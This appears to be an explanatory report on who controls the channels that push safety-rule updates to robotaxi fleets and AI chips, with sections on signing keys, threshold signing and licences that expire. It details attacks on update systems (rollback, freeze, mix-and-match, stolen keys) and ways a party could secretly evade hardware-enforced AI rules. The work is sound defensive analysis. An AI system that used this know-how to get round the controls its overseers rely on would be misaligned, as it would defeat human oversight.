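# Who controls the channel that updates safety rules on deployed AI fleets

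## What an update channel is and who can use it

A fleet is a group of deployed machines or AI agents that take updates from the same source. For example, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had more than 3,000 cars in six US cities in early 2026, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Those cars continue to receive updates long after they leave the factory. Many buses, robots and rented AI agents also receive updates after they are deployed.

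The update channel is the people, keys, servers and links that deliver changes to a fleet's safety rules. Update authority is the power to decide which changes the fleet will accept. The channel and the authority often belong to different parties. For example, a mobile phone company may carry updates to a car without having any say over their contents, while a committee that doesn't operate any of the servers may decide how every car in the fleet drives.

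### Four things that travel through the channel

Program code is the bulkiest material an update channel carries. Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025) estimate in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* that a fully self-driving prototype could run on more than 250 million lines of code. No company can call its cars into a workshop each time an engineer finds a fault, so operators rely on over-the-air updates, which are sent over a wireless or internet link.

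Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how an AI model behaves. New weights can change how a car reacts to pedestrians even if no engineer has written any code about pedestrians. Bhattacharjee and Shi advise operators to send weights and sensor calibrations as one signed package, and to keep the previous copy on the car so it can switch back immediately.

A rule update changes what a system may or must do without changing its main program. The rule may be a map boundary, a speed limit, a filter or a written instruction. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo reserves the right to adjust its operating limits, including the areas where it drives, "for some or all of its AVs at various times".

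Direct commands, such as "stop" or "pull over", go to one machine at one moment.

In two 2026 recalls, Waymo changed the rules on where and when its cars could drive before it had fully corrected their software. On May 18, seven Waymo cars drove into active construction lanes on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. The next day the company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving. Corrected software began to reach the cars on June 16 and had reached every car capable of driverless operation by June 29, six weeks after the incidents, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that Waymo filled in for the US road-safety regulator. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The other recall concerned an earlier fault, in which cars slowed for flooded lanes but did not always stop. Waymo tightened the weather limits and changed the maps on all affected cars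 by April 20, while it was still developing the full remedy, according to a letter from NHTSA.

Rules can take effect quickly because the car already has the code to obey them, but they are blunt. A map boundary cannot teach a car to recognise a construction zone, so Waymo's quick fix meant suspending freeway service, which it began to resume only on June 25. Fast updates can also cause faults. Bhattacharjee and Shi warn against changing maps, models or driving policies separately from the code, because the planning software may then expect information the car does not have. A closure presumably avoids this problem when it uses a map format the car already reads.

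Direct commands do not scale in the same way. Axios reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for its whole fleet, or roughly one for every 43 cars, who mostly give the cars advice. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph but had never done so in US on-road operations, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told him that its staff can take over and drive at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on seven companies. All seven said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report contrasts this with a federal crash-safety investigation, which found that a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

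### How one street closure reaches the cars

When a building catches fire and a robotaxi company wants to keep its cars off the street, the news usually comes from outside the company. PERF's *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles and Policing* (2025), from an American association of police leaders, describes several routes. Austin's dispatch system automatically emails the companies about critical fires. Police calls change too quickly for that, so an Austin lieutenant sent the companies a list of keywords to watch for on a social media feed. In San Francisco, dispatchers who reroute city buses also have instructions to phone the robotaxi companies and ask them to geofence the same area, which means marking it on the cars' maps as a place to avoid. Phoenix police also phone the companies, but find it slow. Leaving aside California's geofencing orders, the police request a change and the company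 makes it.

A car can also report road changes itself. Waymo (2020) described cars that compare live sensor data with their onboard maps, reroute when the road has changed, and share the change with the operations centre and the rest of the fleet in real time.

*A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) defines roles that make the next steps easiest to follow. It was written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The design is meant for small connected devices, but the paper notes that it also suits configuration data, such as a closed street. A real company may merge some of the steps.

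An author writes the update by turning the news into a precise instruction, such as "no entry to this block, starting now." At a robotaxi company, the author is someone in mapping or operations, or an automatic process.

**Approved.** In Moran and colleagues' design, an update's author cannot launch it. The device operator, who runs the fleet from day to day, makes that decision. In practice, the amount of human approval varies widely. A committee restricted Waymo's freeway driving, but when the company's cars detected road changes, its mapping team checked them only "in some cases", according to Waymo's 2020 account.

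An update is signed when someone who holds the signing key attaches a digital signature to the update file. The signing key is a very large secret number paired with a public number. A computer produces the signature from the secret number and the exact contents of the file, and anyone with the public number can check that the signature matches the file. The check fails if even one character of the file changes. Without the secret number, nobody can in practice produce a signature that passes.

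To distribute an update, a server stores the signed file and a network operator carries it. Neither can alter the file without invalidating the signature, but either can fail to deliver it. Fleet operators prefer to roll out code in stages. They send the update to a few cars, watch the data that comes back, and widen the group only if nothing goes wrong. Emergency closures are too urgent to roll out this way, so a mistaken one spreads as fast as a correct one.

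Before using an update file, software on the car checks that its signature matches a key the car trusts, and that the file is intact, meant for this car, and newer than what the car already has. The trusted public keys are installed before any update arrives. Whoever installs them, usually the manufacturer, also sets what each key holder may change.

A car installs new code only when it is parked with enough charge, so a large fleet can take days or weeks to update. A street closure, however, has to take effect while cars are driving.

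**Reported back.** A tracking system tells the operator which cars have the change and which are still waiting for it.

A signature shows only that somebody with the key signed this exact file, not that the street needed closing, that the right manager agreed, or that the key was still in the right hands (the next section covers defences against stolen keys). Moran and colleagues call an update "essentially authorized remote code execution", so it matters who can authorize one. Whoever decides which keys the machines will trust has the most authority, because that party can add or remove every other signer.

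Waymo handles most of these steps itself. It owns every car in both recalls, and according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it used its own information about the software on each vehicle to identify which ones had the flooding fault. A city that buys buses has less control if the manufacturer keeps the software keys. The city owns the buses and employs the drivers, but the manufacturer decides what software the buses will accept.

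### Five ways to use the channel as power

Everyone who holds a step in this chain can do something with it. The street closure gives an example of each use.

| Use of the channel | In the street example | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Push a change | Close the street to all cars, or only to some | Whoever approves and signs |
| Withhold a change | Never send the order that reopens the street | The author, the approver or the server's operator |
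| Disable the device | Widen the closure to the whole city, or order each car to stop | Anyone who can push rules or send commands |
| Block someone else's change | Refuse a signature that the closure needs | A required co-signer, or an owner who controls installation |
| Forge a change | Send a false closure that the cars accept | A key thief, or someone who deceives the real key holder |

Operators ordinarily use the channel to push updates, and this is mostly welcome. After one of its cars blocked an ambulance on the way to a shooting in Austin, Waymo said it had expanded its "Avoid the Area" zone for emergencies, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. But the words "some or all" in the company's California filing matter, because an operator that can send a rule to chosen cars can treat one district or customer differently from the rest, and the others may never notice.

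Withholding an update leaves less of a trace than sending one, because nothing arrives. It can also happen unintentionally. When a vendor goes out of business, owners may have no way to get critical fixes, a problem that Moran and colleagues say technical standards only partly address.

Someone could disable a fleet remotely with an ordinary map update, without a special kill switch. According to Waymo's filing, its cars are designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically a safe stop at the roadside, when they meet conditions outside their operating limits. If the company shrank the permitted area to nothing, using the same kind of map change as the street closure, the cars should in principle pull over one after another. Milder versions are routine. PERF notes that the company suspended service in part of downtown Los Angeles during the 2025 protests.

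People standing beside the car also have some control over it. A police officer can switch off a Waymo's self-driving by opening a door, but needs the company to put the car into manual mode before driving it away. At the Austin shooting, an officer in contact with Waymo took nearly a minute to disengage the system and move the car into a parking garage.

Withholding an update means keeping back one's own change, as when a manufacturer doesn't release a fix. Blocking means refusing someone else's change, as when a fleet owner doesn't let that fix in. Moran and colleagues describe a way for the owner to do this, in which devices can require signatures from both the update's author and the operator. Threshold signing extends the idea by requiring a set number of key holders to agree. Any party with such a veto can stop an urgent, good rule as well as a bad one.

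The street closure is more vulnerable to a false request than to a stolen signing key. If a company acted on a false dispatch email without checking the sender, its own staff would write the closure and sign it properly, and it would pass every check on the car. How easy that would be depends on how the company verifies requests, which the signature on the finished file doesn't show.

### Rules on the provider's server and rules inside the model

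Each robotaxi holds its own copy of the map, so if the link fails, the car still has the last rules it received. With most AI models that people reach over the internet, the provider instead keeps the weights on its own servers, together with any filters and usually a system prompt, the standing written instructions that it places before every user's conversation. The provider can edit that text on all its servers without anyone else's approval, and new conversations everywhere then run under the new version. The customer's machine downloads nothing, so it has no signature to check, and the customer can return to an older version only if the provider still offers it.

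When a customer hosts the model, control is nearly reversed. The rules that training put into the weights come with the file, and the provider cannot change them unless the customer installs a new one. The provider also cannot switch the model off unless the surrounding software has an expiry date or must contact the provider for permission. It can still withhold the next version, but the customer can keep an old version for years, or train the model further and weaken a rule that the provider meant to be permanent. If the provider discovers a dangerous fault, it can only offer a fix and hope the customer installs it.

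The two kinds of rule also differ in how precisely anyone can change them. An engineer can delete a sentence from a system prompt in seconds and see that it is gone. A trained rule is spread across the weights, so changing it takes more training and then tests to find out what else changed. In practice, changing a trained rule is closer to a code update than to a street closure.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

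The evidence about who controls an update channel is uneven. Design theory can prove that a scheme resists a given attack if its assumptions hold. Researchers who take apart a bus or robot can show that somebody could stop it remotely, but not that anybody intends to. Forensic investigations reconstruct what an attacker did, as far as the surviving records allow, and accidental failures show how much of a fleet one change can affect. Company statements are often the only source on internal decisions, and they need a close reading. Waymo's safety chief told the Senate that outsiders cannot "hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely", as quoted in SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*, but that answer covers remote driving and doesn't address forged rules. An Austin police lieutenant told PERF that Waymo once reported that a car had stayed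 within its parameters, and an officer's body camera then showed it breaking the law. Disputes and court records bring out facts that one side would have preferred to keep quiet, though each side presents them in the way that suits its argument. Statutes establish who may give an order, but not who is able to carry it out.

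## How signed updates are designed to survive a stolen key

A device that trusts one signing key will install anything signed with that key, no matter who signed it. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) compared the updaters of Firefox, Google and several versions of Linux, and found no systematic defence against a stolen key in any of them.

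Recovering from a theft was also hard. In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server where staff signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux. A passphrase protected the signing key, but staff typed it on that same server, so the intruder may have captured the passphrase. Fedora then sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old one, but a thief with the old key could have done the same. Around the same time, an intruder at Red Hat, another Linux supplier, got malicious versions of a remote-login program signed with the company's key. Red Hat believed the key itself had never left its special hardware. That didn't protect its users, because devices accept any file signed with the key, even if the intruder never had a copy of it.

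Trusting more keys can make an update system less secure. In an essay carried by MacSurfer, a Debian Linux user counted nine keys that the computer would accept for updates. Any one of them was enough to approve an update, so a thief had nine targets instead of one.

Samuel and colleagues built two defenses into The Update Framework, a design that grew out of the updater for the Tor anonymity network. One is threshold signing. If a file needs signatures from three of five keys, a thief with two keys can't sign it (the next section works out the odds). The other is to give each key a narrow job, so that the keys most exposed to theft can do the least harm.

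### Attacks that reuse genuine files

An attacker who controls the link to a device can do damage without stealing a key. Suppose version 41 of a robotaxi company's map lets cars use a freeway ramp, and version 42 closes the ramp for construction. The company has properly signed both.

In a rollback attack, the attacker sends version 41 to a car that already has version 42. Version 41's signature is still valid, so a car that checked only signatures would start using the ramp again. Version counters prevent this because the car stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower.

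A counter does not protect a car that still has version 41 from a freeze attack, in which the attacker answers every request for updates with an old message that lists 41 as the latest version. The car then keeps using the ramp. The company can defend against this by putting an expiry date on each message that lists the latest version, though it then has to keep signing new ones. When only expired messages arrive, the car's software can report that something is wrong, but it still cannot get version 42.

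A mix-and-match attack combines genuine files that were never meant to run together. Suppose map 42 works only with version 8 of the driving software, and the attacker delivers the new map but holds back the new software. Neither file is older than what the car already has, so the counters don't catch the problem. The car ends up with the kind of mismatch Bhattacharjee and Shi warn operators about. A signed list of the versions that belong together prevents this attack.

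### Four roles with separate keys

The Update Framework assigns these defences to four roles, each with its own keys and threshold. It does not interpret the contents of an update, so the same scheme can carry a program, model weights or a map.

The root role specifies which keys are valid for each role, including itself, and how many signatures each role needs. A device leaves the factory with the root's public keys installed. The holders of the matching secret keys should keep them offline and rarely use them. When the Python Software Foundation began adopting the framework for its public software library in October 2020, it live-streamed the ceremony where it created and first used its keys, according to a timeline from The Update Framework.

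The targets role signs the list of files that devices may install. The list gives each file's length and hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. The targets role can also delegate signing. For example, a mapping team might receive a key that is valid only for files in the map folder. The targets role can cancel that permission by signing a new list without it.

The snapshot role, which the 2010 paper called "release", signs a record of the current version of every targets list. This record defends against mix-and-match attacks.

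The timestamp role signs a short statement that identifies the current snapshot. Each statement soon expires, so the role signs a new one at frequent intervals even when nothing has changed. Signing this often has to be automated, so the timestamp key sits on a connected server, where a thief is most likely to reach it. Samuel and colleagues define the risk of a key as the probability of its theft multiplied by the harm the theft would cause. They concede that nobody can put reliable numbers on either, but the definition still implies that a key this exposed should have very little power.

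Emergency rules fit this arrangement badly. The specification forbids automated keys for any role that devices ultimately trust for the files they install, so a person with an offline key has to sign each new targets list. That is reasonable for a monthly software release but slow for closing a street around a burning building. An operator could delegate only street closures to a key at a staffed emergency desk. A thief who took that key could tamper with closures but not replace the driving software, though false closures alone might stop a fleet. Expiry dates pose a similar problem. A timestamp that lasts a day lets an attacker hide a closure for a day, but one that lasts five minutes will cause any car that loses its signal in a long tunnel to report a possible attack.

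### What the device checks, in order

The device first records the time and uses it for every expiry check in the session, so that a slow download doesn't fail halfway through. It then works down from the root:

1. It looks for a root file numbered one higher than its own, and repeats this until it finds no newer one. Each new root file needs enough signatures from the old root keys and enough from the new ones. The last file must not have expired.
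2. It downloads the timestamp and checks the signatures, the version number and the expiry date. If the version is the same as before, there is nothing new and the session ends.
3. It downloads the snapshot and compares it with the timestamp. It checks the signatures and the expiry date, and rejects the snapshot if any targets list has dropped to a lower version or disappeared.
4. It compares the targets list with the snapshot, then checks the list's signatures and expiry date.
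5. It downloads the update itself, accepting no more data than the stated length, and compares the hash.

The double signature on a new root file lets a company change its most important keys without visiting each device. For example, if the old root file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, at least two of the old keys and three of the new ones must sign the new file. A car that has spent two years in storage can verify each root file it missed, in order, until it reaches the current keys.

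A thief who briefly holds the right keys could exploit version counters by signing a file with an enormous version number. Devices would then treat every later genuine update as a rollback. To undo this, the company replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys through the root. Devices then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files and restart the count.

An expired file ends the update session but doesn't stop the machine. The framework reports the problem and leaves the response to whoever built the update system. A robotaxi company, for example, would have to choose between letting its cars drive on old rules and pulling them over. If it pulled them over, anyone who could block the timestamp for long enough could stop the fleet without a key.

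### What a thief can do with each key

The table follows the analysis by Samuel and colleagues. It assumes the thief has enough keys to meet a role's threshold and can also answer the device's requests for updates.

| Keys the thief holds | Install a malicious file | Freeze the device | Mix versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Yes, until another role's file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
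| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Yes, until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Yes, until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Stolen targets keys can be more dangerous than the targets row suggests. A thief with only those keys can sign a malicious list, but devices will ignore it until signatures from the snapshot and timestamp roles cover it. Many organisations automate both roles. If the server signs whatever list it finds, the thief only has to get the list onto the server. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the targets role may then have "essentially full responsibility" for what devices install.

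A thief with enough root keys can assign new keys to every other role. According to the framework's specification, safe recovery is then nearly impossible, and the owner should assume that the attackers have already taken over the machines.

Adopters of the framework set their own signature thresholds and may even use one key for everything, which the framework describes as insecure. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, requires at least two root signatures but only one targets signature for official releases of its Morphir tools.

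None of this helps if the software on the device skips a check. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Improper Validation of Integrity Check Value in go-tuf*, the version of the framework written in the Go programming language did not check for rollback correctly, so an attacker could make devices install older software with known faults. In February 2026 the Go Vulnerability Database listed another fault in the same code, which did not properly validate the signature threshold for delegated roles. The maintainers have fixed that fault, but it affected one of the framework's central protections some 15 years after the framework was published.

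### Uptane, the version for cars

A car contains dozens of small computers, called control units, from many suppliers, and the manufacturer has to work out which combination of software suits each car. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos, 2018) argues that having to decide this afresh for each car pushes manufacturers towards systems that sign updates with a key stored on the server, where a single break-in can expose many vehicles.

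Uptane uses two repositories. The image repository holds the software files, known as images, and people sign its lists of approved images with offline keys. The director repository assigns images to each car and signs those instructions automatically with an online key.

*ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) describes how a car receives an update. Each control unit signs a statement of the software it is running. One unit, the primary, gathers these statements into a vehicle version manifest and sends it to the director with the car's identification number. The director determines what every unit should run and signs instructions tied to each unit's serial number. The primary downloads the instructions and the images, checks the director's information against the image repository's, and sends the files to the other units, which check them again.

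A thief with only the director's key can choose among approved images but cannot add a new one, while a thief with only the image repository's keys can approve a malicious image but cannot instruct any car to install it. The director can also treat one car differently from the rest. Uptane's deployment guidance has a section on location-based updates with the sub-heading "Government updates", so its designers evidently expect some instructions to depend on where a car is and what a government there wants.

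Some control units are too weak to run every check. Uptane lets them use partial verification, in which a unit may check only the director's signed instructions, without comparing them with the image repository. Those units again rely mainly on a server that signs automatically.

Uptane also lets a control unit sign its reports with a symmetric key, a secret shared by the unit and the director. Symmetric keys are faster, but according to Uptane's guidance they give attackers more to target, because the director needs online access to them. An attacker who copied a key from the director could presumably forge that unit's reports.

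### Does Uptane leave room for rollback?

The main criticism of Uptane is that a thief with the director's key may be able to order cars to install an old, faulty image if the image repository still lists it. Every signature would be genuine. Uptane's deployment guidance has a section on preventing rollback attacks after a director compromise, but it appears under "Enhanced security practices", which suggests that a basic installation may not have the full protection.

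Shoker, Alves and Esteves-Verissimo (2023), in *ScalOTA*, complained that nobody had publicly set out Uptane's procedures in rigorous mathematical form. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, did so for version 2.1 of the standard. They used one program to work out which messages an attacker could forge or replay, and another to search for any sequence of steps that would break a security rule. They tested eight rules in nine situations, from no attacker to a compromised supply chain, and concentrated on units that use partial verification. The search reached an answer in 69 of the 72 cases and found all five known weaknesses and six new ones.

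Lorch and colleagues found that an attacker who can tamper with messages inside the car needs only the director's keys to force a rollback, not keys from both repositories as earlier analysis had suggested. The same attacker could also make a partial-verification unit accept malicious software, which is more serious than a rollback. Needing access to a car's internal network is an obstacle to attacking a whole fleet, but the paper cites many demonstrations of such access, including thefts of recent cars.

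Lorch and colleagues also found a rollback that needs no stolen keys. It works if the carmaker omits two optional features: raising the version number whenever a repository changes its signed lists, and including image version numbers in those lists. With both features in place, the search did not finish when the attacker was inside the car but had no keys. They presume that this rollback is impossible, but have not proved it.

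Their freeze attack exploits the fact that many control units have no accurate clock and rely on a time message from outside. An attacker blocks that message and replays old instructions. The unit compares the expiry date with the last time it received, so the instructions still look current. The standard had no instruction for units to stop when the time message was missing. According to one part of the deployment guidance, the primary should carry on, but according to another, all units should abort.

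Uptane's standards body confirmed the six new weaknesses and suggested changes to its documents. The analysis covers the written design, so it cannot establish which cars are exposed. Lorch and colleagues report that developers are integrating Uptane into Automotive Grade Linux, which carmakers including Toyota, Ford and Mercedes use. But the security company Red Balloon could not find a well-supported public version of Uptane that it could get working for a contest at a 2024 hacker conference, according to its *Hacking Secure Software Update Systems at the DEF CON 32*. It used The Update Framework instead and asked contestants to get around the framework's protections to perform a rollback.

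Asokan and colleagues raise a different objection, that neither Uptane nor The Update Framework verifies that a device has properly installed an update. Their own design requires the device to give its local operator cryptographic proof of the installation. Verification matters to anyone who has to rely on a company's word that every car has received a safety fix.

### How vehicles hold their keys

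The manufacturer usually keeps the secret signing key in a hardened device on its own premises. The car holds only the public key, which nobody else should be able to replace.

*Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) reviews the hardware security modules that protect these keys in production vehicles. A typical module is an isolated part of a chip with its own processor and memory. The main processor can use the module to check a signature but cannot read or change what the module stores, even if a hacker has taken control. When the control unit starts, permanent code on the chip checks the first piece of software, which checks the next, and so on. The module can also keep version counters in tamper-resistant memory or record them by permanently burning tiny fuses, so wiping the unit's ordinary storage doesn't make it accept an old version.

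These modules have little protected memory and often a fixed number of slots for keys. Cars stay on the road for 10 to 20 years, but their startup code and root keys often cannot be changed after manufacture. The signature methods that experts expect to withstand quantum computers may need much larger keys than today's modules can hold. Permanent keys also limit recovery after a theft, because The Update Framework's process for replacing root keys works only if the device can store the new keys and stop accepting the old ones.

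Medam and Bruce also list common mistakes. Manufacturers reuse one signing key across several product lines, so a single theft can affect all of them. Some leave debugging connections open in finished cars, fail to check all the information that accompanies an update, or have weak protection against rollback. Medam and Bruce don't count how often each mistake occurs, so we can't tell from their review how well a typical car is protected.

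The chip maker may control the permanent code that runs first, while the carmaker controls the keys for later updates. Separate keys should stop a break-in at one company from exposing the other's secrets. But they don't protect against an employee who misuses legitimate access to the signing system, because the module will accept that employee's signature as valid.

### What a valid signature does not prove

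As with the street closure, a valid signature doesn't show that an update is right or safe. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (Halder, Ghosal and Conti, 2019) criticises one early design because it cannot detect altered software that comes from a trusted source. Any system that checks only signatures has the same weakness. Samuel and colleagues explicitly exclude the problem by assuming that the people who write and manage the software have their own secure procedures.

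A signature also doesn't show that the signer was willing. The blog post *The giant security hole in auto-updating software* points out that a signing key is often held by one person, whom criminals could coerce by kidnapping a child or with much milder threats. It proposes giving keys to six people and requiring signatures from any three of them. That makes secret coercion harder, but if all six work for the same company, a single order from their employer or a court might produce three signatures.

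A signature also cannot show that a file was built only from the intended source code. An attacker who alters the code before signing gets a genuine signature on a malicious file, as happened in some of the hijackings covered later. Some publishers now attach a record of how they made each file. For example, PyPI (2026), Python's public software library, displays such a record for the Python version of The Update Framework. The record identifies the automated service that signed the September 2026 release and links to an entry in a transparency log. A user can confirm from this which publisher the file came from, but would still have to inspect the source code for tampering.

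## Designs that split the power to change the rules

Whoever signs updates governs the fleet. A threshold scheme, which requires a minimum number of signers to approve each update, divides that power only if the signers answer to different bodies, such as the company, the city and a safety regulator. The cryptography can't ensure this, because it works the same way when all the signers answer to one body.

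Some of the most detailed plans for sharing this power concern the chips that train and run AI models. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose adding two parts to these chips: a "guarantee processor" that checks what the chip computes against a set of rules and can stop it, and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering. The rules will have to change as AI does, so the chips need an update channel, and Petrie and Aarne want one that no single party controls. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the power to set the rules could go to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the hardware as still conceptual. The procedure for approving updates, however, would suit any fleet whose devices can check signatures.

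### How a device counts signatures

For threshold signing, each device stores a list of n signers with their public keys, and the number k of them who must sign. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, a device that receives an update does the following:

1. It computes the hash of the file.
2. It goes through the attached signatures one at a time and skips any from a signer who is not on its list.
3. It skips any signer it has already counted, so nobody can sign three times.
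4. It checks the signature against the hash and that signer's public key. If they match, it adds the signer to the count.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

The device compares names but cannot check whether the people behind them are independent, so a company that holds three of the five names has three votes.

Different updates can require different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for an update to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a fixed range. On a robotaxi fleet, for example, two of five signers might set a speed limit between 15 and 65 mph, while new driving software would need four. The car would enforce the range itself, so two dishonest signers could slow the fleet down but not set a limit of 100 mph.

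### What each threshold costs

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any given key, and each signer has a 10% chance of being unavailable or refusing when the fleet needs an update. Assume for now that these events are independent. A thief who steals k of the n keys can forge an update. A genuine update fails if at least n−k+1 signers are unavailable or refuse, because fewer than k are left to sign it.

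With three of five signatures, the thief needs three, four or five keys. There are ten ways to choose three keys from five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five, so the chance of a forgery is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

Replacing 0.05 with 0.10 and 0.95 with 0.90 gives a 0.86% chance that three or more signers are missing. The same method gives the other rows.

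| Signatures needed | Chance a thief can forge an update | Chance that missing signers block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys is safer than relying on a single key, both against forged updates and against held-up ones. If any one of the five keys is enough, an update almost never fails to go out, but a thief needs to steal only one of them. Requiring all five makes forgery nearly impossible but would hold up about two in every five updates that the fleet needs.

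The best threshold depends on what the update does. Suppose that failing to stop a fleet in an emergency is ten times as bad as stopping it by mistake, and that emergencies and attempted forgeries are equally common. Multiplying the probability of each error by its severity and adding the results gives an expected harm of 0.23 when one of five signatures is required, 0.027 for two and 0.087 for three, so a stop order should need two signatures.

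Loosening a rule is different because the fleet can usually wait. Suppose a forged order to reopen a freeway is 100 times as bad as a delay in reopening it. Counting a delay as 1, the expected harm is 0.12 if three of five signatures are required, 0.08 if four are required and 0.41 if all five are required. Loosening should then require four signatures.

A low threshold for stopping also gives any two signers a kill switch. False stops are dangerous too if they strand passengers or block an ambulance. One compromise would let two signers stop the fleet for an hour and require a third to keep it stopped.

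### When one government can reach several signers

The table is too optimistic if the same event can affect several signers at once. Suppose three of the five signers live in one country, and there is a 2% chance that its government will order all three to sign something. Under a three-of-five rule, the chance of an illegitimate update rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%. If all five signers live there and the order reaches all of them, even a five-of-five rule has a failure rate of about 2%, some 64,000 times the figure in the table. Additional signers in the same country would make almost no difference. (A later section covers the FBI's attempt to make Apple sign weakened iPhone software, which was an order of this kind to a single signer.)

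If an update needs approval from k of n signers, a government that controls k signers can approve any update, and one that controls n−k+1 can block every update. To be safe from one government, a fleet must have fewer signers within that government's reach than either number. Under a three-of-five rule, both numbers are three. Under a four-of-five rule, a government that controls two signers can block every update but cannot approve one alone.

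A government that stays under the limits could still gain the power to change the rules by stealing keys. If it has two signers under a three-of-five rule, it needs only one more key. If each of the other three keys independently has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 14%.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a treaty in which states themselves sign the rules for AI chips. In its basic design, a few major states or blocs act as approvers and must all sign each change. No state can then use the rules against another, but the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. Smaller states might share one approver's seat.

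The main alternative is voting, in which a supermajority could overrule a state that blocks a needed safety rule. The supermajority could also act against that state, for example by slowing down the type of chip it mainly uses. The paper predicts that major states would bargain for enough votes to block changes alone, which would bring the veto back. It gives that number as n−k, which is one too few, because under a three-of-five rule two refusals still leave three signers who can go ahead.

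A veto is most dangerous when held by a state that has secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips. That state can refuse to sign the fix, leaving everyone else bound by rules it can ignore.

### Amending the rule for amendments

An update can also change who signs later updates or how many signatures those updates need. Petrie and Aarne include this ability because signers may lose keys, companies may close and governments may fall out.

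Splitting approval among several signers leaves a loophole if the approval procedure is easier to change than the safety rules. Suppose a fleet requires four of five signatures to loosen a safety rule but only three to change the approval procedure. Three signers can lower the requirement from four to three and then loosen the rule. To close the loophole, an amendment to the procedure must require at least as many signatures as the strictest rule it can change. The Update Framework's root role adds a further check by requiring signatures from both the old and new key holders.

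A very high threshold has the opposite problem. If amendments need all five signatures and one signer permanently loses a key, nobody can replace that signer through the update channel. The owner would have to reset every device by hand, if the hardware allows it.

Designers may want to make some rules permanent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses a "baseline ruleset" of this kind, which it compares to a bill of rights. Under such a ruleset, a chip whose current rules had expired could still run small computations, whatever the signers wanted. A looser version is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. Device owners could enforce a ratchet themselves if they were free to refuse updates, because they would install only the updates that gave them more options.

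Both protections limit abuse by future signers, but they also limit repairs. If the permanent rules have a security flaw, the signers cannot fix it without the owner's cooperation. A ratchet also prevents the signers from adding restrictions when they discover a new danger. A more precise limit, such as a ban on rules that favour particular states, would be fairer, but nobody knows how to write it in a form a chip can check.

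### Licences that expire

A signed rule has no effect on a device whose owner doesn't install it. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose requiring each chip to receive a new licence at regular intervals. The licence sets the lowest version of the rules that the chip may run. The guarantee processor stops the chip if the licence expires or the chip's rules are older than that version. A licence is a signed file, so someone can carry it by hand to a data centre without an internet connection.

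The length of the licence determines how soon a new rule takes effect. With a 90-day licence, a chip that renewed the day before a rule changed can run on the old rule for another 89 days. If renewal dates are spread evenly, a third of the chips must follow the new rule within 30 days and half within 45. Shorter licences reduce the delay, but they create more work for operators and make an outage at the licence issuer more serious. If licences last an hour, a two-hour outage at the issuer stops the whole fleet.

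Measuring time is also difficult. The chip needs a secure clock or a counter of its computing cycles. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could defeat the counter by leaving chips idle and saving their permitted use for later.

Anyone who issues licences can disable a device by not renewing its licence. To make this harder, a design can accept a licence from any one of several issuers, as in the table's one-of-five rule, so that a device stops only if all of them refuse. With the same probabilities, there is a 0.001% chance that all five fail to renew a licence, but a 23% chance that a thief can steal at least one key and keep banned chips running.

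Deadlock among the signers creates a similar danger. If each version of the rules lasts three months and the signers cannot agree on the next one, every chip stops. One signer could threaten a deadlock to win concessions. The treaty design therefore requires everyone's signature for a new version but lets a majority extend the current one. Extensions can also be a way to cheat.

### Proving that nobody signed

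Anyone can check a signature, but proving that a key holder did not sign something is much harder, because key holders can sign in private and signing leaves no mark on the key.

Suppose all the approvers agree on stricter rules, but a single signature is enough to extend the old ones. One approver publicly signs the new version and secretly signs an extension of the old one for its own data centres. Its chips accept the extension as valid and cannot detect that a newer version exists.

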